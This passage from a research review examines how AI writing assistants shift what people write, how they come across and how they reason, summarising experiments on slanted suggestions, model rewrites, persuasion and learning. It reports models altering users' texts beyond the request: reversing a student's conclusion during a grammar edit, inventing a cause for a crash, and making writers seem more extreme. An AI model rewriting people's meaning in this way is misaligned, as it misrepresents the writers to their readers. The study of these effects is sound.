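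| Assistant favoured | Words on interests | Words on work | Words on hospitality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests | 19.6 | 5.6 | 37.5 |
| Work | 7.3 | 14.3 | 28.8 |
| Hospitality | 10.2 | 6.2 | 40.7 |

People with the work assistant wrote more than twice as much about work as either of the other groups. The effect was weaker for hospitality, probably because anyone introducing themselves to guests will write about hosting. This didn't require people to change an opinion or say anything untrue. A nurse who likes hiking can write about her job or about hiking, but her guests will get a different first impression from each.

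The differences remained when Poddar and colleagues controlled for how many suggested words people accepted, which suggests that just reading the suggestions affected what they wrote. This evidence is weaker than the table's, because people chose how much to accept. The researchers who labelled the topics also knew which assistant each person had used, which could have swayed their decisions in borderline cases. Since nobody wrote unaided, the experiment can't show whether the interests assistant led people to write more about hobbies or the other two led them to write less about them.

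Another way to stop the writer from influencing the suggestion is to show everyone the same one. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write about a short story by O. Henry, with or without a fixed AI text beside the editor. They compared every response with that text, including those from people who hadn't seen it. Responses from people who had seen it were closer to it in wording, structure and sentiment, but not significantly closer in meaning. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Everyone also answered the same questions about the same story, so their answers may already have been too similar in meaning for the text to bring them much closer.

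### Tone

Suggestions can also change how much praise a text contains. An honest reviewer of a restaurant with good food and slow service could choose to emphasize either one.

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018), in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, asked 38 people to review four restaurants they had visited, two better than average and two worse. Participants typed on their phones, using a keyboard that offered phrases as "shortcuts". It favoured positive phrases for half of the reviews and negative phrases for the other half. Other people rated the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. The average was 1.22 with the positive phrases and 0.98 with the negative ones. This gap was about three-quarters of the difference associated with an extra star in the writer's own rating.

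The amount of negative content hardly differed between the two keyboards, probably because the "negative" keyboard wasn't very negative. Its phrases scored slightly above neutral on average, so the experiment compared strongly positive suggestions with mildly positive ones. The participants also rated the restaurants again after writing, and their star ratings didn't differ significantly between the keyboards. The more positive suggestions made the reviews warmer without detectably changing the participants' opinions, though 38 people may be too few to detect a small change.

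In a second study, *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos found that people who were shown suggestions wrote shorter image captions, with fewer words that the system hadn't predicted. This is a different kind of selection because it works against details the model doesn't expect, which may be the ones that make a picture worth describing.

### Where writers resist

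Writers resist some suggestions more than others. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024), 414 people wrote short stories, some of them with a keyboard that suggested up to three possible next words. The suggestions fitted gender stereotypes for some stories and went against them for others, for example by referring to a doctor as "she". In some scenarios, suggestions that went against the stereotype led people to write more stories that broke it. But writers overrode these suggestions more often than the stereotypical ones, and stories that broke the stereotype did not outnumber those that followed it in any scenario.

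One explanation is that people had a character in mind before any suggestion appeared. If so, an assistant should most influence the parts of a text that the writer hasn't thought about yet. Another explanation is that single-word suggestions are too short to have much effect. Arnold and colleagues found that the phrases their system generated tended to be more positive than what reviewers had written, while its single words were not clearly more positive or negative. Baumler and Daumé didn't test longer suggestions, so their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

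### Assistants that nobody has slanted

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the slant. The exception is the last result from Arnold and colleagues, which came from their system before they had skewed it. To keep it balanced, they had trained it on equal numbers of reviews at each rating from one to five stars. Its suggestions still leaned positive, most strongly at the start of a sentence, where the writer's own words constrain them least.

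That system was much simpler than a modern language model, but modern models also add frames that nobody asked for. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) compared news summaries from 27 systems with summaries by people, and found that several large language models framed the news more often than the human writers did, including in stories about health and science. Rates varied a lot between models and topics. The study examined summaries rather than suggestions made to someone writing an essay, and a high rate of framing doesn't show which frames a model prefers. Still, the findings suggest that a writer who asks an assistant only to condense some facts may also get a judgment about which ones matter.

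## How rewriting changes meaning and the impression of the writer

Comparing a rewrite with the original shows what changed, but agreeing on whether the change matters is harder. New wording may alter a claim, and even when it doesn't, it may give readers a different impression of the writer.

### Style, claims and impressions

In one of the student essays that Abdulhai and colleagues studied, the writer concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so perhaps America isn't ready for them. The researchers asked Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to revise the essay for grammar. In the model's version, "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", and America isn't ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently.

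Replacing "perks" with "benefits" and "cons" with "drawbacks" only changes the style, but reversing the comparison changes the claim. The reversal is also clumsy, because the cars' advantages now appear as a reason for not being ready for them. The model also deleted "perhaps", which makes the conclusion firmer and may make the student seem like a more confident person to readers.

Rewriting can greatly change the impression a writer gives while keeping the subject and main point. In *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, Chen and Chen (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. It turned the comment "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into a prediction that another incident was only a matter of time, which kept the forecast but removed the contempt and the mention of a drunk. The model replaced 36% of the words in an average message. Afterwards, software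 trained to rate messages could still identify topic and sentiment about as well as before, but its hostility ratings tracked people's ratings of the originals only 42% as well. Human readers may notice cues that the software missed. The loss also depends on the model. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B changed only 10% of the words and hid almost none of the hostility.

A change in style is sometimes hard to distinguish from a change in meaning. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of personal narratives, discusses the difference between "I can't stop crying" and "I cannot stop crying". Both report the same fact, but the narrator sounds more distant in the second. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), researchers told models to polish academic claims while preserving their meaning. Annotators agreed that changes in meaning were uncommon but disagreed about which claims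 had changed, so any count of altered claims depends partly on the annotator.

### What models do to a finished draft

The self-driving car essays date from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the 86 first drafts, along with the expert comments the students had received, to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

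The students kept most of their vocabulary when they revised. The researchers measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their word frequencies differ more. Most student revisions scored between 0.2 and 0.3 against the first draft. When the researchers asked for a general revision, Claude Haiku's versions averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's scored above 0.7. The three models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%, while the students typically changed their use of any part of speech by less than 5%.

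The essays became less personal but more emotional. Positive words rose by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%, though the paper's introduction overstates this as "roughly doubling" both. Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that preference tuning is the cause. A model that learns to please raters in general, without knowing what a particular writer wants, may learn to be convincing in every way it can, adding both emotion and statistics.

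The students' revisions also moved their essays in different directions in embedding space, whereas the models moved most essays the same way, into a region that contained no human-written essays. The researchers describe this shared direction as support for self-driving cars. They base that description on reading examples, since embeddings are a disputed measure of meaning and reveal little about which side a text takes. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) concluded in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* that models mostly keep a text's core content when they polish it.

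The models' instructions explain some of these results. The paper describes one request as "minimal edits", but the actual instruction was to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. A human editor with those instructions would probably change a great deal too. The grammar prompt was limited to grammar, but the model also received the expert's comments, some of which were about content. Without those comments, grammar edits moved the essays only about a third as far. GPT-5 mini, also without comments, moved essays nearly five times as far when told to rewrite them as when told to fix the grammar.

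The evidence shows that these models change a text freely when the request leaves room for it, but not that they are unable to correct grammar without changing the argument. One student's essay opens with a group of friends who swerved off a slippery road and hit a tree on the way to a birthday celebration. The student never says what caused the crash. In the general revision, GPT-5 mini blamed it partly on the driver's impaired judgement and a lapse of attention. In the "minimal" revision, it added that the accident had haunted the student. A writer who skimmed either version could end up making a false statement about injured friends.

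The same essay shows why the students' own revisions are an awkward standard for judging whether an edit preserves meaning. The first draft weighed both sides and ended by saying that the student was wary of automatic cars and wouldn't buy one. In the second draft, the student argued outright that society should not popularise them. The model's grammar edit stayed closer to the original position than the student's revision did. But the student's change isn't a distortion, because the student is entitled to take a firmer view. A revision's distance from the first draft therefore doesn't show whether it says what its author wants to say.

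### When the model writes much of the essay

In a randomised trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, with or without a language model. The 27 heavy users, who had the model write at least 40% of their text, produced a share of neutral essays that was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, than the group without a model. Light users' essays were much like those of the group without a model.

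Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as other participants and reported struggling about as much. Their essays contained half as many pronouns and relied more on statistics and expert opinion. Two of these essays, which the paper prints in full, cite the same 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton for the claim that income beyond $75,000 a year adds little happiness. Participants were not allowed to use other sources, so these two probably got their account of the study from the chatbot.

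People chose how heavily to use the model, so the heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with. The chat logs behind the two printed essays fit this explanation fairly well, since both users got balanced essays because they asked for them. One user asked for a thesis that money meets basic needs but can't bring true happiness by itself. The other asked for an objective opening, then a subjective paragraph, then one that did justice to both. The first user's thesis may still have come from the model, which had just offered a list of ideas that included the point that money matters less once people have met their basic needs.

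Another weakness is that GPT-4o judged which essays were neutral. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the heavy users' essays fail to convey their actual opinions, but the questionnaires never asked participants for their own answer to the essay question, so there is no recorded opinion to compare each essay with.

### Peer reviews

Because participants in a paid study have little reason to care about an essay on happiness, Abdulhai and colleagues also looked at reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference. Its rules forbid reviewers from generating reviews with AI, but detection software classed 21% of the 75,000 reviews as AI-generated. They picked about 9,000 papers that had received one review classed as AI-generated and one classed as human-written, so that both sets of reviews covered the same research.

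The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the human reviews gave 4.13. The difference is 0.3 points, or about 7%, although the abstract gives it as "a full point" and the results section as 10%. About 17% of human reviews listed clarity among a paper's strengths, compared with 12% of the AI-generated ones. About 2% of human reviews and 4% of AI-generated ones listed reproducibility, meaning that other researchers could repeat the work. Human reviewers also criticized a lack of clarity more than twice as often, perhaps because models can follow badly written papers more easily than tired people can.

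Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. Someone who breaks the rules to save time might have written a more generous or less careful review even by hand. The comparison also concerns reviews that a model wrote, so it is better evidence about people who hand a judgement over to a model than about people who have a model polish their own.

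### How the writer comes across

AI rewriting may preserve every claim in a text and still mislead readers about what the writer is like. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested this in three studies. In total, 2,939 people in the UK wrote political opinions with and without AI. Without knowing that AI was involved, 11,091 readers then rated the texts on 29 dimensions, including how clear each text was and how much they thought its author earned.

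In the main study, each of 1,501 writers received three political propositions, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. For each, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's full paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

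Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of those edits were slight. They preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. Saving effort can't explain this preference, since they had already written a paragraph themselves.

Readers' impressions changed on all 29 dimensions. With AI, writers seemed 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale, and more optimistic, friendlier and less angry. They also seemed better educated (odds ratio 5.3) and richer (odds ratio 4.4). For example, if a reader had a 30% chance of thinking that a writer had a degree, an odds ratio of 5.3 would raise that chance to about 69%. Readers were also much more likely to think the writers were native English speakers.

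Röttger and colleagues asked the writers how they would feel about an assistant having various effects. A score of 100 meant that they were entirely happy with the effect, and 50 that they were ambivalent:

| How the text or writer seemed | Change with AI (points out of 100) | Writers' acceptance (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
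| More extreme politically | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, yet they approved paragraphs that made them seem so. These may be consistent, because an average shift of 4.5 points is hard to notice in one's own paragraph, and a writer who did notice might accept it in exchange for seeming much better informed.

The less a writer gave the model, the more it changed how they came across. Averaged over the 20 dimensions with 100-point scales, impressions shifted by 10.5 points when the model had only the agreement rating and by 10.2 when it had the list of reasons. They shifted by 6.0 points when it had the full paragraph and was asked to "improve" it, and by 4.8 when it was asked to "rewrite" it. The average shift was similar for all three models, between 8.6 and 8.8 points.

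AI changed readers' impressions most for writers who came across weakly on their own. Writers whose own paragraphs seemed unusually lacking in confidence gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence with AI, while those who already seemed very confident gained 2.6. Part of that gap is probably due to chance. Each paragraph had only about ten readers, so some writers scored low because they happened to get harsh ones, and they would have scored higher the next time even without AI.

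### Three remedies

Röttger and colleagues first tried telling writers about these effects. In a second study, 669 writers went through the same procedure, and most saw a pop-up notice before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between the two paragraphs. Some notices mentioned effects that writers welcome, and others mentioned effects they dislike, such as AI's tendency to make their political opinion seem more extreme. None of the notices reliably changed how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it. Warnings also failed to stop inline suggestions from shifting people's attitudes, possibly because those warnings were too vague. The notices in this study were quite specific, so vagueness can't be the whole problem.

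In a third study, with 769 writers, the researchers tried another remedy. They added 113 words to the prompt, explaining that AI makes writers seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that the model should preserve their position. Writers seemed 6.2 points more extreme than in their own paragraphs with the instruction and 7.4 points more extreme without it, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). The researchers call the instruction ineffective, though it may still have a small benefit.

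Reranking worked better, cutting the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. The system generated ten candidate paragraphs and used two reward models (models trained to score text) to choose among them. One predicted where readers would place each candidate's position on the issue. The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict where readers would place the writer's own paragraph. The system chose the candidate whose predicted position was closest to that of the writer's paragraph, penalising candidates more for being too extreme than for being too moderate.

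But people preferred the AI paragraph less often with reranking (48.8% of the time) than without it (58.9%). The chosen paragraphs also did less to make writers seem confident, clear and knowledgeable. Readers tend to see the same paragraphs as extreme, confident and clear, so a system that avoids extreme paragraphs loses some confidence and clarity. Röttger and colleagues infer that developers have little incentive to build a less distorting assistant. That seems right if developers compete on which paragraph users pick, although some could choose to accept a drop of ten percentage points.

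### Trust and persuasion

In two further studies by Röttger and colleagues, readers' behaviour differed along with their impressions. In the first, 802 readers received 20p for each paragraph and could pass any part of it to the author. They were told the author would get three times the amount they passed on and could send some back, so a larger sum indicated more trust. Readers passed on 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In the second, 7,996 readers gave their views on political propositions before and after reading a paragraph. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' views 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the human ones.

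Both advantages were larger where AI had changed readers' impressions most. In the 200 pairs of paragraphs where impressions changed most, the AI version earned 2.49p more trust and moved opinions 2.87 points further. In the 200 where they changed least, it earned 0.58p more and was not detectably more persuasive.

The researchers conclude that the effects come from distortion and not from AI assistance as such. Their design can't establish that, because they sorted existing pairs by how much the impressions had changed. AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the group with the largest changes probably contains many poor human paragraphs that almost any competent rewrite would have beaten. Their measure of distortion also includes clarity and informativeness. A simpler explanation is that clearer, better-informed writing persuades people, whoever improved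 it.

### More neutral or more extreme

Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy users of a model wrote more neutral essays, while Röttger and colleagues found that AI made writers seem more extreme. Both findings could be correct because the studies differ in almost every important way.

The studies set different tasks. "Does money lead to happiness?" can reasonably be answered "up to a point", and a model with no further guidance will probably answer that way. The UK writers had specific proposals to support or oppose, and their models always received at least a rating, which indicated which side to take. A model given only a rating of 75 out of 100 for agreement may well write a straightforward case in favour, without the doubt that kept the writer from answering 100. The added extremity was greatest when the model worked from a short list of reasons, which leaves out most of a writer's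 hedging.

Self-selection could explain much of the neutrality in the money trial, because the heavy users chose to use AI heavily. It could explain little of the extremity in the UK study, where every participant got an AI paragraph and the researchers compared it with one by the same person. The researchers excluded the 15.7% of cases in which the writer clearly preferred their own version, but the results held when they included those cases.

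The studies also measured different things. GPT-4o sorted the money essays into for, against and neutral. An essay that confidently argues that money helps only until people have met their basic needs might count as neutral but still strike a reader as opinionated. Readers in the UK study tended to rate the same writers as both confident and extreme (a correlation of 0.60), so confident prose may explain some of the apparent extremity.

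In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the author's voice and meaning. They used classifier programs to estimate how likely each post was to be in favour of its topic. The models tended to push posts on a topic in the same direction, whichever side the author was on. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for example, moved posts towards the "in favour" side on every topic except atheism.

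A push towards support makes supporters sound more extreme and opponents more moderate. A study that averaged over both groups could find more neutrality, more extremity or no change, depending on how many of each it recruited. Clearer writing might also raise the classifiers' scores, which measure how recognisable a position is as well as how strong it is. But clearer writing should make opponents more recognisable as opponents, so it wouldn't push both sides the same way.

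Of the two original findings, the extremity result is more secure, at least for short political paragraphs, because it compares texts by the same people and doesn't depend on who chose to use AI. A study could test the neutrality result by randomly assigning people to heavy or light AI use, asking for their opinions first, and having both human readers and a model judge the essays.

### When the writer approves

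Writers in the UK study read the AI paragraph, could change it, and usually preferred it to their own, so "distortion" may not be the right word.

There is a good case that using AI to change how one comes across isn't misrepresentation. People are entitled to decide how they present themselves, and few would accuse a job applicant of misrepresenting herself because a friend had tidied her cover letter. A person's unaided writing is also an imperfect record of what they think. Someone who writes haltingly may seem less sure than she is, and an assistant could correct that. Just over half of the writers who preferred the AI paragraph said it was because it reflected their opinion better.

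Röttger and colleagues asked writers about themselves on some of the same dimensions that readers rated, such as confidence, and found that AI made the readers' impressions less accurate. This counts against the view that assistants mainly help awkward writers come across as they really are, since that should have made the impressions more accurate. Writers' approval of the text is also weak evidence, because they edit so little and many of them say they would object to some of the effects they let through.

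Readers have not agreed to have the messages they receive rewritten. Chen and Chen simulated a moderator who uses software to find the most hostile messages when half of the senders polish theirs with an assistant. The software caught 73% of the most hostile senders who wrote unaided and 6% of those who used an assistant. Some of the senders it missed may have reconsidered an insult and now stand by the polished message. Others are just as hostile as before and would be glad to go undetected.

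A writer's approval of an assistant's rewrite is fairly good evidence that the text says what she means, but poor evidence that it gives readers an accurate impression of her, because she may be content for them to have a wrong one.

Her opinion may also have changed. The UK writers rated their agreement before they saw the AI paragraph, and experiments with inline suggestions show that a few minutes with a slanted assistant can shift people's views. If the paragraph persuaded some of the writers who approved it, it would exaggerate their original opinion but accurately report their new one. Asking them to rate their agreement again after reading it would show how often this happens.

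## Whether assistants change how people reason

Reasoning here means how a person finds, weighs and connects reasons. A finished text is poor evidence of it, because a writer can approve a text that says exactly what she means without having worked out why she thinks so.

Worries about how assistants affect reasoning combine three claims that need different evidence. The first is that people put in less mental effort while using an assistant, which researchers can test by measuring effort during the task. The second is that people do worse afterwards on their own. To show that, researchers have to take the assistant away and give everyone the same new task, preferably days or weeks later. The third is that people who use the same assistant come to argue in the same way. To show that, researchers would have to compare the unaided reasoning of many people, because essays drafted with one model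 may look alike even if the writers' own habits haven't changed.

Less mental effort isn't necessarily a loss. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes cognitive offloading as using a physical action, such as writing notes or typing into a calculator, to reduce the mental demands of a task. A shopper who uses a written list, for example, may remember less than if she had memorized it, but that only matters if she loses the list.

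The psychologists Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to describe people adopting an AI's answer with so little scrutiny that it replaces their own judgement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their three experiments, in which 1,372 people could consult an AI on reasoning puzzles. Accurate advice improved their scores, but faulty advice left them with lower scores than people who had no AI. Consulting the AI also made them more confident, even when it led them to wrong answers.

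### Effort during the task

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more, according to PPC Land's *Study reveals complex shift in workplace critical thinking due to AI tools*. Lee and colleagues also found that the kind of thinking shifted towards checking information, fitting the AI's answers into the work and overseeing the task.

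A survey like this is good evidence of how the work feels, but it can't show whether anyone reasoned worse. Trust in the AI may make people careless, but people may also trust it most on easy tasks, which need less thought, and a survey can only partly allow for that. Self-ratings can also miss real differences. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), people's ratings of their own critical thinking after an essay task barely varied with chatbot access, although their essays did.

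Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, tried to observe mental effort directly. They divided 54 people into three groups of 18. One group wrote with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools. Each person wrote three short essays in separate sessions, with 20 minutes to answer a question such as whether we should always think before we speak. Electrodes on the scalp recorded voltage changes (electroencephalography, or EEG), which the researchers used to estimate connectivity, meaning how strongly activity in different brain regions was linked.

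People without tools had the strongest connectivity, search users came next, and ChatGPT users had the weakest. The ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them. The quoting result is hardly surprising, since people tend to remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted in. The brain recordings are harder to interpret. Kosmyna told a reporter that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, and it may mean deeper engagement, inefficient thinking or an overwhelmed brain, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*

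### The "cognitive debt" reading

The paper's subtitle refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt", which suggests harm that builds up with use and appears later. The main evidence for this comes from a fourth session, in which 18 participants swapped conditions and wrote again on a topic they had already covered. Participants who switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided had weaker connectivity than people who had worked without tools from the start.

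But this was the ChatGPT users' first unaided essay in the study, whereas the comparison group had practised. The ChatGPT users may have lacked that practice rather than lost any ability. Nobody had recorded them writing unaided at the start, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations. The neuroscientist Adam Green pointed out that returning to an old topic may also draw on different mental resources from starting a new one. Connectivity rose when people switched from writing unaided to using ChatGPT, which he told the reporter is the opposite of what one might expect.

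Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the study needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. For the more usual 80% chance, it would have needed about 100, still nearly twice as many as took part.

They also question the EEG analysis. It may have involved up to 1,000 statistical tests, and the researchers didn't clearly explain how they corrected for chance findings. Its "significant connections" are links that were stronger in one group than in another, so having fewer of them doesn't necessarily mean a group had less brain activity. In one frequency range, the ChatGPT group had more of them than the group without tools. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of which of the two groups that swapped conditions quoted their essays more accurately.

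Critics' best argument against "cognitive debt" is that people who relied on Google could quote their essays about as well as people with no tools. If handing work to a tool builds up debt, the Google users should have had some trouble. The term has spread anyway, and its meaning has changed. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that it can also mean a software team's fading shared understanding of its own system, which has nothing to do with brain recordings.

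### Finding arguments with a chatbot

Zhi and colleagues came closer to measuring reasoning. They asked 393 people to play city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water pollution it had caused if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants received seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their decision. They could use a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for each valid argument, for citing a document and for assessing how far to trust it, and lost points for errors, repetition and invented material.

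| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

The abstract reports that having the chatbot from the start "impaired" performance when people had enough time. That is a little too strong, because no two scores in the 30-minute column differ significantly. There is firmer evidence that extra time helped people much more if they had started without the chatbot.

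The number of arguments people came up with themselves may explain this. Among people who started alone, those with 30 minutes made about two more arguments of their own than those with 10, not counting any that appeared in the chatbot's answers. Among people who had the chatbot from the start, the extra time added almost none. This fits what Bhat and colleagues heard from writers who began judging suggestions before they had finished looking for ideas.

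However, late access had the benefit of making people's arguments less one-sided. Zhi and colleagues measured one-sidedness as the gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer, so five against and none for would score 5. Among people given 30 minutes, the average was 4.41 for those without a chatbot and 3.42 for those who got it late, although both groups made about the same number of arguments. Eight of the 48 late users had argued only against the offer, then added about two arguments in favour that the chatbot had also given. They may have weighed these arguments carefully or just added them for balance, and either would lower the score.

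An assistant's design may matter less than how people use it. Umarova and colleagues (2025) expected autocomplete to hinder idea generation and a "Socratic" assistant, which asks questions, to help (*How Problematic Writer-AI Interactions (Rather than Problematic AI) Hinder Writers' Idea Generation*). The Socratic assistant did lead to more ideas, but how actively writers took part was associated with a much larger difference. Sessions produced the most ideas when writer and assistant built on each other's ideas, and the fewest when most ideas came from the AI. Some writers turned the Socratic questions back into suggested sentences. But the study didn't assign writers to be more or less active, so the association may partly reflect that people who arrive with plenty of ideas contribute more of them.

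### Tests without the assistant

The best evidence on later performance comes from experiments that randomly gave some people an AI, took it away and then tested everyone. Liu and colleagues ran such experiments on fractions and reading comprehension. Those given the AI could ask GPT-5 for help in a sidebar. It already had the solutions to the fraction problems, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

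*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024) reports a field experiment in high-school maths. Two other teams studied writing. Lira, Rogers and colleagues had people practise rewriting cover letters in *Learning from examples* (2025). Contractor and Reyes had undergraduates write an essay on an unfamiliar topic in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). Fan's *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of these experiments, along with one by Barcaui that tested people 45 days later.

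| Experiment | Task with or without AI | People | When tested without AI | AI group compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions | 585 | Immediately | Solved 71%, against 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | Reading comprehension | 168 | Immediately | Solved 76%, against 89% |
| *Generative AI Without Guardrails* | School maths | About 1,000 | Later exam | Scored 17% lower |
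| Barcaui, as reported by Fan | Studying | 120 | After 45 days | Scored 11 points lower |
| Lira and colleagues, second study | Cover letters | 2,238 | Same day and next day | Better by *d* = 0.38, then 0.41 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Essay on a new topic | 211 | Immediately and after a week | Better by 0.27 standard deviations, with a smaller gain after a week |

The table leaves out the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, which found a larger gap on fractions (57% against 74%). They had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems. Since the AI could solve those problems, the weakest participants were more likely to stay in the AI group. In the second experiment, they fixed this by testing everyone unaided beforehand.

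Liu and colleagues also argue that AI makes people give up more easily. In the reading test, the AI group skipped 8% of the problems and the control group skipped 1%. In the second fractions experiment, the rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so some may have skipped problems just because they were annoyed at losing the AI.

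Both gains in the table come from writing. In the cover-letter study, people practised with a tool that applied five writing principles they had just learned. They made about a quarter as many keystrokes as people practising alone, yet wrote better letters afterwards. In a follow-up, people who only read an AI-written example did just as well as those who used the tool, so the benefit probably came from seeing an example. But GPT-4o marked the test letters on the same five principles, so the study is good evidence that people can pick up a style from an AI but weak evidence about their reasoning. The comparison group also set a low standard, because a day later people who had practised alone did no better than people who had not practised at all.

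Contractor and Reyes tested knowledge of the topic, which is closer to reasoning. Students who had AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching. An earlier version of the paper reports that the AI hardly changed the quality of their essays while they had it. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

Liu and colleagues found a similar split in their second experiment. People who mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the test problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI solved 89%, far more than the control group, which had no AI either, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, even though the short pretest hadn't shown it. The people who asked for answers may likewise have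 been worse at fractions or less determined, so asking for answers may not be what lowered their scores.

The school experiment provides stronger evidence, because the researchers chose which kind of help students got. Fan reports that a standard chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores. This doesn't prove that the hints worked by making students think, since students can use hints lazily too. Fan notes that none of the experiments in her review randomised how much of the thinking people did themselves.

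Other studies found little change either way. Fan describes an experiment with 117 people, by a different Fan and colleagues, in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what the writers learned. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found neither a later loss of skill nor a gain. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people with AI did better while they had it, but had no reliable advantage afterwards. After the unaided round, they still rated their success more highly than the control group did.

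In most of these experiments, the control group practised while the AI group had help. Lower scores afterwards may therefore mean that AI users learned less, rather than that they lost a skill they already had. This distinction may not matter much for a student, but it matters more for an experienced writer who has an assistant draft her emails, since she already knows how to write them. None of these experiments tested whether such a writer argues less well after a year of using an assistant this way.

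The evidence on longer use is observational. Fan's *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers eleven quarters of data from a commercial learning platform after ChatGPT's release. Fan reports that students spent less time on maths problems that AI could easily solve, and that their results fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones. That pattern is hard to explain without AI, though the study concerns maths and not writing.

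### Learning a bias from an AI

Evidence from tasks other than writing suggests that people can absorb an AI's habits of judgement. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time. The answers were noisy, and the network improved its predictions by exaggerating their slight lean towards "more sad".

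New participants then worked with this AI. On each of 300 trials they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. They had called 49.9% of the sets sad before working with the AI. By the last block of trials, they called 61.4% sad in their first answers. They gave those answers before seeing the AI's answer for that set, so they had picked up its bias rather than just deferring to it. People who saw other humans' answers instead did not become more biased. An accurate AI improved people's judgements.

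Only part of this applies to writing assistants. The participants made the same split-second judgement hundreds of times, and the AI's verdict appeared straight after each one. Someone writing an essay has time to think and rarely faces the same question twice. The closest equivalent may be a small choice that comes up often, such as whether to soften a criticism in an email. The experiment makes it plausible that people would learn an assistant's habit in such choices and keep it when writing alone, but it didn't test that.

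### The argument that shared models narrow reasoning

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that shared models may narrow how people reason as well as how they write. The review, published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026, also covers language and perspective. Its argument about reasoning depends on five premises.

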